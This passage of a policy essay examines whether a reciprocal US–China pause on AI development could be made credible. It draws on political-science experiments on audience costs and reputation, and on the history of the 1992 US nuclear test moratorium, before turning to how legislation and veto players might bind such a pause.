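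Officials find it hard to act together against a leader because anyone who moves alone may go to prison. Each will join a plot only if enough others seem likely to, so they have to sound one another out, and a leader who controls the secret police can learn who is talking. A leader who controls appointments can also fill the top posts with people who would lose their jobs if he lost his. Political scientists call a regime in which the leader has this kind of control *personalist*. One of Weeks's examples is Kim Il Sung, who once purged 17 of the 26 members of North Korea's Politburo.

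In a typical single-party state, officials rise through the party and can expect to keep their careers under the next leader. When Soviet officials removed Khrushchev in 1964, they waited until they were sure of support from the KGB, the secret police, which he did not control. Nearly all the top officials kept their positions afterwards. Foreigners could see that he was vulnerable because the London *Times* had reported on his political troubles both before and after the Cuban missile crisis.

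Weeks tested this argument on records of military disputes, sorting autocracies by type. Democracies had no significant advantage over most types in showing resolve, but they did better than personalist rulers, monarchs who govern without their families, and governments too new or unstable for outsiders to read. Downes and Sechser's objection to earlier statistical work probably applies here too, because many recorded disputes contain no threat that a leader could have backed down from.

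China has long counted as a single-party state, but the label fits less well under Xi Jinping. China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, Xi's allies filled the party's top committee in 2022, and he has since removed several of the country's most senior generals. Weeks treats purges and repeated dismissals as signs to foreigners that a leader rules alone. American officials who read China this way will doubt that anyone in Beijing could punish Xi for breaking a pledge. His hold on power reduces the risk that a new leader with different aims will take over during a pause, but it also means nobody can stop him from changing his mind.

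Even officials strong enough to remove a leader may not want to punish him for ending a pause. After the Cuban missile crisis, the *Times* reported that Khrushchev was facing criticism at home for removing the missiles, a concession to the United States. Officials who resent such concessions might also resent a pause and be glad to see it end. Weeks sees no reason for autocratic elites to mind a bluff less than voters do, since both want a competent leader whom other countries believe. That argument applies to a pause only if Chinese officials care more about being believed in Washington than about getting ahead in AI.

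### Protest as a signal

Chinese leaders can also expose themselves to pressure from protesters at home. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that foreign governments can learn about Beijing's intentions from whether it allows protests against them. Such protests are politically damaging to suppress and may turn against the Chinese government itself. Allowing them makes it harder for the government to back down, so it looks more determined. If it stops them, it gives up some support at home for the sake of better relations. ChinaFile's *Powerful Patriots*, a summary of Weiss's book on protests between 1978 and 2012, describes stopping protests as a credible signal of reassurance.

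In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo, the Chinese authorities let angry crowds surround the American embassy in Beijing. But in 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, they kept students off the streets.

Allowing nationalist protests ties the government's hands, because protesters will turn against it only if it backs down. Suppressing them is closer to a sunk cost. Nationalists will resent it whether or not the government later keeps its word, so a government that planned to break its promise could do it too. Beijing can therefore use protests more effectively to back up a threat to resume AI development than to back up a promise to pause it.

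The signal also works only if people would otherwise protest, and a halt to training runs is unlikely to draw large protests. Complaints about a pause would more likely appear online, where Chinese censors delete posts every day, so an American analyst would struggle to tell whether deleting a few thousand more had hurt the government at all.

### How Chinese citizens judge a leader who holds back

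A leader who agreed to a pause would first have to defend it at home. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, asked how Chinese leaders could make a concession acceptable to the public. In a 2015 survey experiment in China, participants read about an invented conflict with Japan. Quek and Johnston compared approval of a leader who simply made concessions with approval of one who backed down in one of five other ways.

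| How the leader backed down | Approval compared with simply conceding |
|---|---|
| Pledged economic sanctions instead of force | Higher |
| Appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country | Higher |
| Cited the cost of conflict to China's development | Higher |
| Accepted mediation by the United Nations | Higher |
| Gave way to American military threats | Lower, especially among nationalists and hawks |

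These results suggest that Beijing could more easily justify a pause arranged through the United Nations than one that seemed to follow American threats. The Chinese foreign ministry's call for "genuine multilateralism" in December fits this, though the ministry may have had other motives. The results also show that Chinese leaders have considerable room to explain a change of course, which makes it easier for them to enter a pause but could also help them leave it.

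An American president who told voters that an AI pause had locked in an American lead would make the pause harder for a Chinese leader to defend at home. *Win-Win Deescalation* (2024), by Quek and John Koo, tested ways of presenting a concession as a victory, using an experiment in China during the trade war with the United States. Some of them reduced the domestic political damage to the Chinese government. But when the American side claimed victory in the same way, this could undo the Chinese government's efforts, even if the United States had backed down.

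Weiss and Dafoe (2019) studied leaders' rhetoric in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, using two survey experiments in China about its territorial and maritime disputes. One experiment used an invented scenario, and the other reminded participants of selected recent events. Participants disapproved more of a government that did nothing if it had first explicitly threatened force, which is evidence that something like an audience cost exists in China. But they approved of vague threats even when no action followed.

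Participants also viewed restraint more favorably when the government justified it by pointing to future success. A Chinese leader could defend a pause the same way, by saying that the country was waiting until it was ready to win. But to American officials, that speech would sound like a plan to restart.

All of these experiments concern governments that hold back in a dispute, and none tested backing in. Different people may object in the two cases. Weiss, drawing on five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites, found attitudes more hawkish than dovish overall, with internet users and elites more hawkish still. A leader who abandons a threat over disputed islands lets these hawks down, but many of them would probably approve if he restarted AI development to get ahead of the United States.

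Chinese people who fear the technology or want stable relations with Washington might object to a restart. They would need influence inside the party for their objections to matter, because a government that had decided to race could censor them more easily than it could censor nationalists. Such people may exist among China's scientists and officials, but a foreign government would struggle to learn how many there are or whether the leader listens to them.

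### What a broken promise does to a country's reputation

Other countries may be harder to placate than a leader's own citizens. In *Managing the Costs of Backing Down* (2024), Quek, Shoko Kohama and Atsushi Tago report experiments they ran in Japan on a real dispute between Japan and China. Some ways of backing down reduced the political damage at home and made citizens think their country's reputation had suffered less, but they generally did not reduce the damage to its reputation among people on the other side. An excuse that satisfies voters may therefore not reduce a government's *international reputation cost*, the trust it loses among other states when it breaks a promise.

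The survey experiment by Makito Takei that Patell and Guest cite measured how breaking a promise of restraint affects a country's credibility abroad. In May 2024, Takei asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that, in the 2030s, either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up. Half of them also read that the build-up could be seen as a departure from an earlier commitment, China's to a peaceful rise or Japan's to military restraint. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments, from 1 (very unlikely) to 4 (very likely). Because the build-up was the same in both versions, any difference was due to the broken promise.

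| Effect of learning that the build-up broke a promise | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in future commitments, on the four-point scale | Down 0.40 | Down 0.16 |
| Share likely to believe future commitments | Down 18 points | Down 5 points, possibly by chance |
| Trust in the government | Lower | Lower |
| Support for the change of policy | No clear effect | Lower |
| Willingness to work with the government | No clear effect | No clear effect |
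| Trust in the country's citizens | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The drop in belief is good evidence that breaking a promise of restraint damages a country's credibility. Takei's test made this effect hard to find, since the promises were vague, there was no crisis and the United States was only an onlooker. A pause pledge would be specific and made directly to the rival, so breaking it could well do more damage.

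Patell and Guest cite Takei's experiment when they discuss audience costs, but Takei asked Americans about foreign governments' promises and did not test whether Chinese or Japanese citizens would turn against their own leaders. The direct evidence on that question still comes from the experiments by Levy, Quek, and Takei and Paolino, whose results conflict.

Participants who had learned of the broken promise believed China less but were about as willing to work with its government on shared concerns, which also raises a doubt about how much the lost trust would matter. If officials reacted in the same way, a government that broke a pause would mainly lose the chance to make further agreements that depend on its word.

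How much a loss of trust matters to the Chinese government depends on what it expects to gain by restarting AI development. Suppose a broken pledge lowered Washington's confidence in the next Chinese pledge from 60% to 42%, below the 50% needed in the earlier assurance game. A second pause would then be impossible. That would hurt a government that hoped to gain a few months and then return to the agreement, but a government that expected to gain a decisive lead would not need a second pause.

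Takei also found that China lost more credibility than Japan, at least on the question about future commitments. This fits a wider tendency to blame a rival's bad behaviour on its character and excuse a friend's. If people in other countries judge the same way, America's allies might excuse an American restart that Beijing would see as a betrayal, and the United States would lose trust mostly among those who already trusted it least.

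### Power and a record of restraint

A country's past conduct can also make its promises more believable. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a threat works only if the other side believes that giving way will bring it peace. They think American threats often fail because the other side doubts this. After the 1991 Gulf War, Tariq Aziz, one of Iraq's senior ministers, complained to United Nations inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack however much it complied. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 after repeatedly seeking assurances that Washington would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States joined a military campaign against his government.

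In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues presented 1,028 Americans with an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu, and promised peaceful relations in return. Some participants read that China was the stronger military power in the region, and others read that the United States was. All of them read that China had agreed in 2020 to divide another group of islands with Vietnam, but some were told that China had since kept to the deal and others that it had pressed for more.

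Participants then judged whether China would keep contesting the American military presence if the United States gave in. Cebul and colleagues found that a record of keeping the Vietnam deal made China's assurance 0.34 points more believable on a five-point scale, while being the stronger power made it 0.18 points less believable. Participants were more willing to accept the demand when they found both the threat and the assurance credible.

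Takei points out that when China broke its deal in Cebul and colleagues' experiment, it also bullied Vietnam, so participants may have reacted to the aggression instead of the broken promise. Takei separated the two in another experiment and still found that participants penalized the broken promise, which makes it more likely that the broken deal accounted for part of the effect Cebul and colleagues measured.

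The finding about power implies that the country ahead in AI can threaten to resume more convincingly, because it would do well in a race, but that its rival will doubt its promise to stay paused for the same reason. Cebul and colleagues say that a powerful state must make up for this with a reputation for restraint. Otto von Bismarck built one for Germany in the late nineteenth century by leaving Austrian territory alone after defeating Austria and by signing a series of treaties. This reputation helped keep Russia and France from allying against Germany for about two decades, until Bismarck's successors undid his work.

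Neither the United States nor China has a record of keeping promises about AI, and American withdrawals from earlier agreements give Beijing reason to doubt a new one. The two governments could start building a record with a limited agreement that each could check, such as a short halt to a single kind of training run. But keeping a small promise is weaker evidence that a government will keep the next one if it has much more to gain by breaking it.

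### Would the rival's officials see what the public sees?

The punishment a leader would face for breaking his word can make his promise believable only if the rival recognises it. In their experiment, Takei and colleagues found that Americans expected a hostile leader to lose support after an empty threat, and they also tested whether this expectation depended on the country's political system. The threat lowered the share who expected the country's people to approve of the leader by 27 points for a democracy and 30 points for a dictatorship. Threats also made an attack seem more likely, by about 22 points for the democracy and 24 for the dictatorship. Neither difference between the two systems was larger than chance could explain.

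Takei and colleagues conclude that leaders of both kinds can tie their hands by making it more politically damaging to back down. Their result only partly supports this, because participants guessed whether the country's people would approve of their leader, not whether disapproval could harm him. A dictator can lose 30 points of approval and remain just as safe, which is why Weeks looks at who controls the police and appointments. The threats may also have seemed believable for other reasons, such as the leader's wish to protect his reputation abroad.

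Intelligence analysts and senior officials would be the ones judging an AI pledge. Takei and colleagues defend their use of ordinary citizens on the grounds that samples of officials are usually too small to reveal modest effects, and that an earlier study of resolve found largely the same patterns among members of Israel's parliament as among the American public. Cebul and colleagues add that officials tend to think further ahead, and so should pay more attention than the public to what happens after a concession. Their results were similar when they looked only at the participants who most resembled policymakers.

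These are reasonable grounds for expecting officials to react in the same direction as the public, but not to the same degree. Takei chose American participants partly because few of them would know what China and Japan had promised, so the 18-point drop measures how people react when they first learn of a broken promise. An analyst who has followed China for 20 years already knows about it, and could also check anything Beijing says about AI against satellite images, chip sales and intercepted messages.

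Officials may also be poor at reading costly signals. In three experiments published in 2016, Quek found that participants with strong resolve were more willing to sink costs to show it, but that receivers did not back down as the senders expected. Takei and colleagues cite the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, who found that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. A president convinced that China will cheat may not change his mind even if a Chinese leader takes a political risk.

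Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, came closer to the people who advise governments by surveying 799 international affairs experts in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India, Australia and elsewhere. The experts assessed an imaginary crisis before and after Beijing issued a public threat, encouraged anger online and allowed street protests. Afterwards, they thought China more likely to use force or economic punishment and less likely to back down, but the policies they favoured generally shifted against Beijing's interests. If China's government used public anger to back up its threat to resume AI development, foreign experts would probably believe the threat, and some might advise their own governments to prepare for a race.

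## What did the 1992 US nuclear test moratorium bind?

Most of the evidence so far comes from survey experiments and from crises in which leaders threatened force. In 1992 Congress also passed a law that resembles a reciprocal pause pledge. The Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment, named after three senators who sponsored it, halted American nuclear tests and made part of the halt depend on what other countries did. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since. But the law forbade all testing for only about 28 months of the following 34 years, so something else must account for most of the restraint.

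### How Congress stopped the tests

The Soviet Union had already stopped testing in October 1990 and France in April 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Russia kept to the Soviet moratorium after the Soviet Union collapsed. Thomas Graham, a senior American arms control official at the time, recalls in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Origin of the Moratorium* that the French decision apparently surprised France's military.

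The House of Representatives voted first, on 4 June 1992. By 237 to 167 it passed an amendment from Mike Kopetski, an Oregon Democrat, to stop American tests for one year. The ban would end early if the president certified that a former Soviet republic had tested, as the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium* (1992) explains. The final law, by contrast, did not name a rival or make one person responsible for deciding whether a rival had tested.

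The Senate passed a longer ban on 3 August by 68 to 26. The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* reported that 17 Republicans and 51 Democrats voted for it despite a White House veto threat. Defence Secretary Dick Cheney called the legislation "irresponsible", and other opponents argued that the Pentagon needed tests to keep its weapons safe and reliable. George Mitchell, the Senate majority leader, replied that a halt was the right response to the French and Russian moratoriums. He also thought it would help President Boris Yeltsin resist officers who wanted to rebuild Russia's arsenal.

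President George H. W. Bush might have been able to block the moratorium with a veto, since the House majority in June was 59% of those voting, short of the two-thirds needed to override one. But the Senate had attached the moratorium to a $22 billion spending bill for energy and water projects. Graham writes that Bush signed the bill reluctantly because it included money for the supercollider, a particle accelerator planned for Texas, which mattered in that year's presidential election. Bush signed on 2 October. The last American test, an explosion of about 20 kilotons in Nevada, had taken place on 23 September, according to National Geographic (2022).

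Bush's signature therefore revealed little about whether he wanted to stop testing. A foreign government could still put some trust in the ban, because a president who wanted to test would have to get Congress to change the law.

### What the law allowed

For the first nine months, until 1 July 1993, the United States could not test at all, whatever other countries did.

From then until 30 September 1996, the United States could carry out up to 15 tests, with no more than five in any one reporting period. The U.S. Code preserves most of the conditions. The president had to send Congress a report listing the planned tests and explaining why they were necessary. Congress then had 90 days to reject the report by joint resolution. Since the president could veto that resolution, Congress would probably have needed a two-thirds vote in both houses to block tests the president was determined to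 carry out.

Most of the permitted tests were for weapons with modern safety features, such as explosives that are hard to set off by accident. In each period, one test could check a weapon's reliability if the president certified that the test was vital to national security. One could also be British, because Britain used the Nevada site. The president's report also had to include a plan for a multilateral ban on all tests by 30 September 1996.

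After that date the United States could not test underground "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test", which would end the ban. A 1963 treaty already prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Some summaries misstate this condition. The League of Conservation Voters (1992) wrote in its account of the Senate vote that testing would end unless the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, tested. The enacted text, "a foreign state", covers every country. The Los Angeles Times described the condition as a test by Russia or any other country, so the League was probably wrong even about the version the Senate passed in August.

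Graham writes that the confusion arose because early drafts named only Russia, and the sponsors widened the wording as a concession to the White House. Officials there hoped that China would test after the United States had used up its 15 tests, which would free the United States to continue. Opponents of the ban had therefore won a way out of it before it became law.

Congress did not add the broad wording, "a foreign state", later. Notes in the U.S. Code show that the sentence already included it before a 2013 amendment, which kept the sentence and added a ban on spending money to maintain the ability to test in the atmosphere. In December 2025 Congress moved both provisions to another part of the code, where *Testing of nuclear weapons* has the same condition and 1996 date.

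Under the 1992 law, one foreign test would end the American ban permanently, even if the country responsible never tested again. Under a reciprocal pause pledge, a government could pause again if its rival did. Congress didn't define "nuclear test" in the clause or name anyone to decide whether one had occurred.

### China tests in 1993

When Bill Clinton became president in January 1993, the nine-month ban had less than six months left. Graham, who had become acting director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, writes that every other national security agency wanted to carry out the 15 tests. He argued against the tests. Most of them were meant to check safety devices that would have cost about $6 billion and that the military did not plan to buy.

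Graham also warned that American tests would probably lead Russia and France to resume testing. In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, were due to decide whether to make the treaty permanent. Graham thought they would probably refuse if the nuclear powers were all testing. The United States was also trying to persuade Ukraine to give up the Soviet weapons on its territory, and he thought Washington would have little credibility if it was testing its own.

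At a cabinet-level meeting in May, Secretary of State Warren Christopher and Defence Secretary Les Aspin replied that the United States should carry out 15 tests because that had been the political deal in 1992. Congress had set 15 as a maximum, but they treated it as an entitlement.

The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, asked for two weeks to study the question. She returned with two experts from the weapons laboratories, who told the meeting that the arsenal would stay safe and reliable for at least ten years without tests. Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he would want to test only if the energy secretary told him it was necessary. Christopher and Aspin didn't change their minds, so the decision went to Clinton. On 3 July he extended the moratorium until September 1994, as long as no other nation tested.

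Clinton had added that condition himself. The similar condition in the law would not apply until October 1996, and until then he could order a limited number of tests whether or not another country tested. Graham remembers Tony Lake, the national security adviser, saying that both the policy and the legislation depended on other countries not testing, but in the law that was true only of the later ban.

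By early September, American intelligence agencies were certain that China was about to test. Lake asked the cabinet group whether the United States should now carry out its 15 tests. Aspin, who had wanted them in May, answered, "Our policy should not be determined by what some people in Beijing do!" Everyone else agreed.

China tested in early October 1993, although more than 20 countries had urged it not to. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (1993) announced that Clinton had ordered the Energy Department to prepare for a possible test the following year. In deciding whether to test, he would consider how much tests would improve the safety and reliability of American weapons, how China and others responded to the call for a global moratorium, progress towards a test ban treaty, and the effect on efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.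 He never ordered a test.

If Graham's account is accurate, the cabinet group had chosen restraint about a month before Clinton ordered the preparations. Clinton may have ordered them to put pressure on China, satisfy critics at home or keep the option of testing in case the treaty talks failed. Graham is describing an argument that he won, so he may overstate how much his own part mattered. But the public record confirms the main point, that China broke Clinton's condition and the United States did not test.

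This is a poor result for the threat half of a reciprocal pledge. China learned that it could test without the United States doing the same, and it continued testing until 1996. France also resumed testing for a few months in 1995 and 1996. American restraint may have helped persuade both to stop, but its effect is hard to isolate because they stopped as negotiators were finishing a treaty that would bind everyone.

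Aspin's remark also shows that a leader who makes a policy depend on a rival's behaviour gives the rival some control over it, and may resent that. The models in earlier sections leave this out. In 1993 the resentment favoured restraint, because the cabinet saw little to gain from testing. A president eager to resume AI development could use almost the same words to reject a pause.

### The administration turns down more freedom to test

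In June 1996, three months before the conditional ban was due to begin, Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid proposed loosening it. Their proposal would have let a president test after September if the United States had not ratified the test ban treaty, although Congress could still have intervened. Senator Strom Thurmond argued in the debate that a president who found a fault in the weapons should not have to wait for Congress to pass a new law (Congressional Record, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1997*, 1996).

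The Clinton administration did not want the extra power. In a letter to Senator James Exon, it said that countries negotiating the treaty in Geneva might take the amendment as a sign that the United States planned another round of tests. It added that preparing a test would take a year or more, leaving time to ask Congress for permission. The Kyl–Reid amendment did not become law.

The administration thus gave up some freedom of action because it expected other governments to notice. But it gave up little, since it believed it did not need to test. Clinton had also said he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if his secretaries of defence and energy could no longer vouch for a weapon critical to the American deterrent.

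### India and Pakistan end the ban

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, and the conditional ban began a week later. It lasted about 19 months. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan did the same later that month. Under the law's wording, India's first test lifted the American ban.

The senators who first wrote "Russia" into the clause were not worried about India or Pakistan, neither of which was in an arms race with the United States. The White House officials who asked for broader wording were thinking of China. Congress still gave an Indian test the same legal effect as a Russian one.

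| Period | What the 1992 law allowed | American nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 to June 1993 | None | 0 |
| July 1993 to September 1996 | Up to 15, after a report to Congress | 0 |
| October 1996 to May 1998 | None, unless a foreign state tested | 0 |
| Since May 1998 | No limit on underground tests | 0 |

The law ruled out testing for two periods, one of nine months and one of 19, or 28 months in total. Another treaty still limits underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but it doesn't prevent smaller ones.

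The United States later had several occasions to resume testing. The Senate rejected the test ban treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), successive presidents nevertheless said they would keep to the moratorium, and the first Trump administration repeated this in its 2018 review of nuclear policy.

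### Why did the United States still not test?

The test ban treaty is one possible reason the United States has not resumed testing. A government that has signed a treaty is generally expected not to undermine it while deciding whether to ratify, and the United States has never withdrawn its signature. But if the treaty had been the main restraint, the Senate's rejection in 1999 should have weakened that restraint noticeably, yet no president tested afterwards. The treaty has still not entered into force, because eight of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so, and Russia has revoked its ratification.

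The difficulty of restarting is a more plausible reason for not testing now than it was at first. The United States would now need two to three years to prepare an explosive test, partly because of safety and environmental rules. When Clinton chose not to resume testing in the summer of 1993, the country had tested in Nevada less than a year before, so restarting should have been comparatively easy.

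Reputation mattered to some officials. Graham's main arguments in 1993 were about how other countries would react, but they did not persuade Christopher or Aspin. The particular stakes he described had also disappeared by the time the legal ban ended, because members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made the treaty permanent in 1995 and the last Soviet warheads had left Ukraine in 1996. The fear that other countries would test if the United States did has persisted. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would "respond in kind" if others tested.

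The best explanation is that the United States had little to gain from more tests. It had carried out 1,054 by its own count, while China is known to have carried out 45. American laboratories could maintain existing weapons with computer models and experiments that produce no nuclear explosion. In 2024 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, said there were "no technical reasons" to test.

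Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, has argued that the United States would weaken its position by testing again, because a world without tests preserves its lead. Russia and China would test too, and they have more to learn because they have carried out fewer tests and have less capable computer models.

In the game from the first section, a state that pauses while its rival races gets the worst result. The United States was in that position in October 1993, when China tested a nuclear weapon, but it was not very worried because one more Chinese test did little to reduce its lead. A government that can tolerate a little cheating by its rival does not need a strong law to keep it from restarting.

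Concern for reputation and for the treaty probably helped keep the moratorium in place, since even modest diplomatic damage can outweigh a very small military benefit. Nobody knows whether these concerns would have been enough to prevent a test if the laboratories had reported a serious fault in an important weapon. No president has faced that choice, but Clinton's condition for leaving the treaty suggests that he would have resumed testing.

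### Trump's order to test "on an equal basis"

At the end of October 2025, minutes before meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea, President Trump posted that he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Michigan Public's *Trump says he wants to resume nuclear testing* (2025) quoted him telling reporters that "with others doing testing I think it's appropriate to do so". Fortune (2025) described the ensuing confusion over whether he meant nuclear explosions or routine missile tests.

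Democrats from Nevada objected immediately, pointing out that Trump's head of the National Nuclear Security Administration had testified earlier in the year that he would not recommend restarting tests, The Nevada Independent reported. A few days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests were "not nuclear explosions" and would check the other parts of a weapon, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Trump* (2025). In mid-December the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear whether or how policy would change.

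In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, explained "on an equal basis" to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva by accusing Russia and China of secretly breaking their moratoriums (*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. He also said it had used *decoupling*, setting off a device in a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

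A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the test ban treaty's monitoring body recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart on that day but could not determine their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake, so it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

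Decoupling helps explain why the evidence is so thin. The monitoring body can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, and smaller ones near some known test sites. Liang cites a 2012 study in which the National Academies of Sciences estimated that decoupling in hard rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-ton test would look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The Academies also warned that a country would struggle to predict how well the method would work, so a cheat would still risk discovery.

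The two sides may not even agree on what counts as a test. The United States now counts any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. Russia and China may consider some very small ones allowed, according to a National Academies report cited by the Congressional Research Service. The American position was also looser in 1993, when, according to Graham, the cabinet group agreed to seek an exemption for experiments with a nuclear yield equivalent to up to four pounds of explosive. Congress did not define "nuclear test" in the 1992 law, so the law does not clearly settle the question.

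The dispute over 2020 hardly matters under American law, because India's 1998 test had already lifted the ban. Trump and DiNanno still justified new tests by accusing other countries, which suggests that they wanted a reason other people would accept, even though the law did not require one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* proposes that Congress restore some control by adding checks on the president's power to resume testing. Congress moved the provision in December 2025, seven weeks after Trump's post, but did not change its wording.

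By December 2026 the United States did not appear to have resumed explosive nuclear testing. NNSA (2026) announced that the country had set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests. A week later, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported that the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear facilities, which China had first proposed. Such visits might make future accusations easier to check, though inspectors visiting a site now would find it hard to prove what happened there in 2020.

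### How far the case applies to AI

The easiest lesson to apply is about what ends the pause. If the United States promised to pause AI until any foreign state resumed, a country with no part in its rivalry with China could release it from the promise. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that China carries out a training run that would end the pause, and the same chance for each of four other countries. Over three years, the chance that China ends the pause is about 14%. If the five countries' decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them ends it is about 54%.

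Naming only China would avoid this problem, but if a third country made rapid progress in AI during a pause, the United States and China would both have reason to worry and neither would have a legal way out. Kopetski's version likewise covered only the former Soviet republics, so a Chinese test would not have counted.

The years after 1998 don't show that a pause on AI would outlast the law behind it. The United States already had the nuclear weapons it wanted and kept them throughout the moratorium, and another test would have taught it relatively little. Pausing AI now would be more like giving up nuclear tests after the first few dozen than after the first thousand, because the next training run may produce a system with the important new abilities that a pause is meant to postpone.

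A country ahead in AI might like a pause because it would preserve its lead, the same reason Hecker likes the test moratorium. The country behind would then have more reason to refuse or to cheat. China kept testing for almost four years after the United States stopped, and joined the moratorium only after completing a further series. A rival that insisted on catching up before it paused AI would be asking for much more than China did, since no one knows how far the leader would have got by then.

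Cheating on an AI pause would also be harder to detect. Seismometers thousands of kilometres away can record a large nuclear explosion, while a training run can pass for a data centre's ordinary work. Even with a worldwide network of instruments, the United States did not accuse China until more than five years after the alleged test, and outside experts still could not say who was right. The United States could wait that long without much risk because it had built its arsenal on more than a thousand tests, but a government that had paused AI could fall several generations of models behind in the same time.

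## How could a law make a reciprocal AI pause binding?

Congress could repeal a law pausing AI at any time, just as it could have repealed the 1992 testing law, so the pause would be binding only to the extent that repeal was difficult. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes laws that make AI products safe, share the profits with workers and expressly end the moratorium. But a later Congress could repeal it in one sentence without meeting any of those conditions. Requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal probably wouldn't help, because most legal scholars think one Congress cannot bind the next.

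### What repeal requires

In political science, a *veto player* is anyone who must agree before a policy can change. George Tsebelis, who developed the idea, argued that policies last longer when there are more veto players and when they disagree more. A president acting alone could end an AI pause made by executive order, but ending one made by law would also require a majority in the House and, under current Senate rules, usually 60 of the 100 senators. This means 41 senators could usually block a repeal.

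This protection has gaps. A simple majority of senators can change the 60-vote rule, as they have already done for confirming judges. Party leaders can attach a repeal to a spending bill that few members dare to reject. The 1992 ban itself became law as part of such a bill. And when one party controls the presidency and both houses, the veto players may all agree on repeal.

Repeal also takes time and happens in public. In the game from the first section, a government might get a payoff of 4 by racing alone, 3 from a shared pause and 1 if both sides race. If it had to spend months arguing for repeal while its rival watched, the rival could prepare to restart on the same day. The government would then get about 1 rather than the 3 from staying paused, so it would do better not to repeal the law. The law does less to prevent a secret restart, though the engineers involved would risk prosecution.

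A president can also leave a law in place and not enforce it. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it by 19 January 2025, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously. President Trump took office the day after the deadline, ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the ban, and extended that order several times during 2025. So a rival would want to know who besides the president could enforce an AI pause.

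### Do legislatures make promises more believable?

Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that legislatures make a country's promises more credible. Legislators who helped to make a promise are less likely to obstruct it later, and because they debate in public, foreign governments can see how much support it has. Martin tested this on American sanctions, food aid and the choice between treaties and executive agreements, and on European integration. She found that European countries whose parliaments had a firm role in European policy were better at putting agreed laws into effect.

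But legislatures may mostly approve promises their members already want to keep. In that case, the vote would show existing support without adding to it, and the next election could remove that support. Martin's European evidence is also about governments that had to carry out an agreed policy, whereas a pause requires a government to keep holding back AI development, which may become more tempting every year.

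Veto players can also stop a government from correcting a broken promise. In *Delivering on Promises*, Peritz examined how governments respond when the World Trade Organization or the European Court of Justice rules against them. Even reluctant governments often changed their policies, but domestic veto players sometimes blocked the change, so the violation continued. If an American company found a loophole in a pause law, 41 senators could stop Congress from closing it.

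Martin's argument is of little use to Beijing. China's National People's Congress voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish presidential term limits in 2018, so an American official would not expect it to stop Xi Jinping from repealing a pause. A law could therefore make America's half of a reciprocal pledge much more believable than China's.

### Which work stops, and whose?

The data centre bill covers sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and either can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or use liquid cooling. An inspector can measure these things, but a company can build just below the limits, so the bill also covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. Companies could still train new models in their existing data centres.

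In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar describe a later bill that defines its main target by ability. It would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Companies would find this definition harder to design around, but they could argue for years over whether a particular model met it. A president who wanted to restart AI development could adopt a narrow reading of the definition.

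A definition can also go out of date. Finke notes that capping the computing power used in training would not stop progress, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns that a fixed list of safety requirements could leave a company devoting 95% of its compliance effort to things that hardly matter. He adds that legislation is much harder to change than a company's own rules. Congress could let a regulator add activities to the ban while keeping sole power to remove them.

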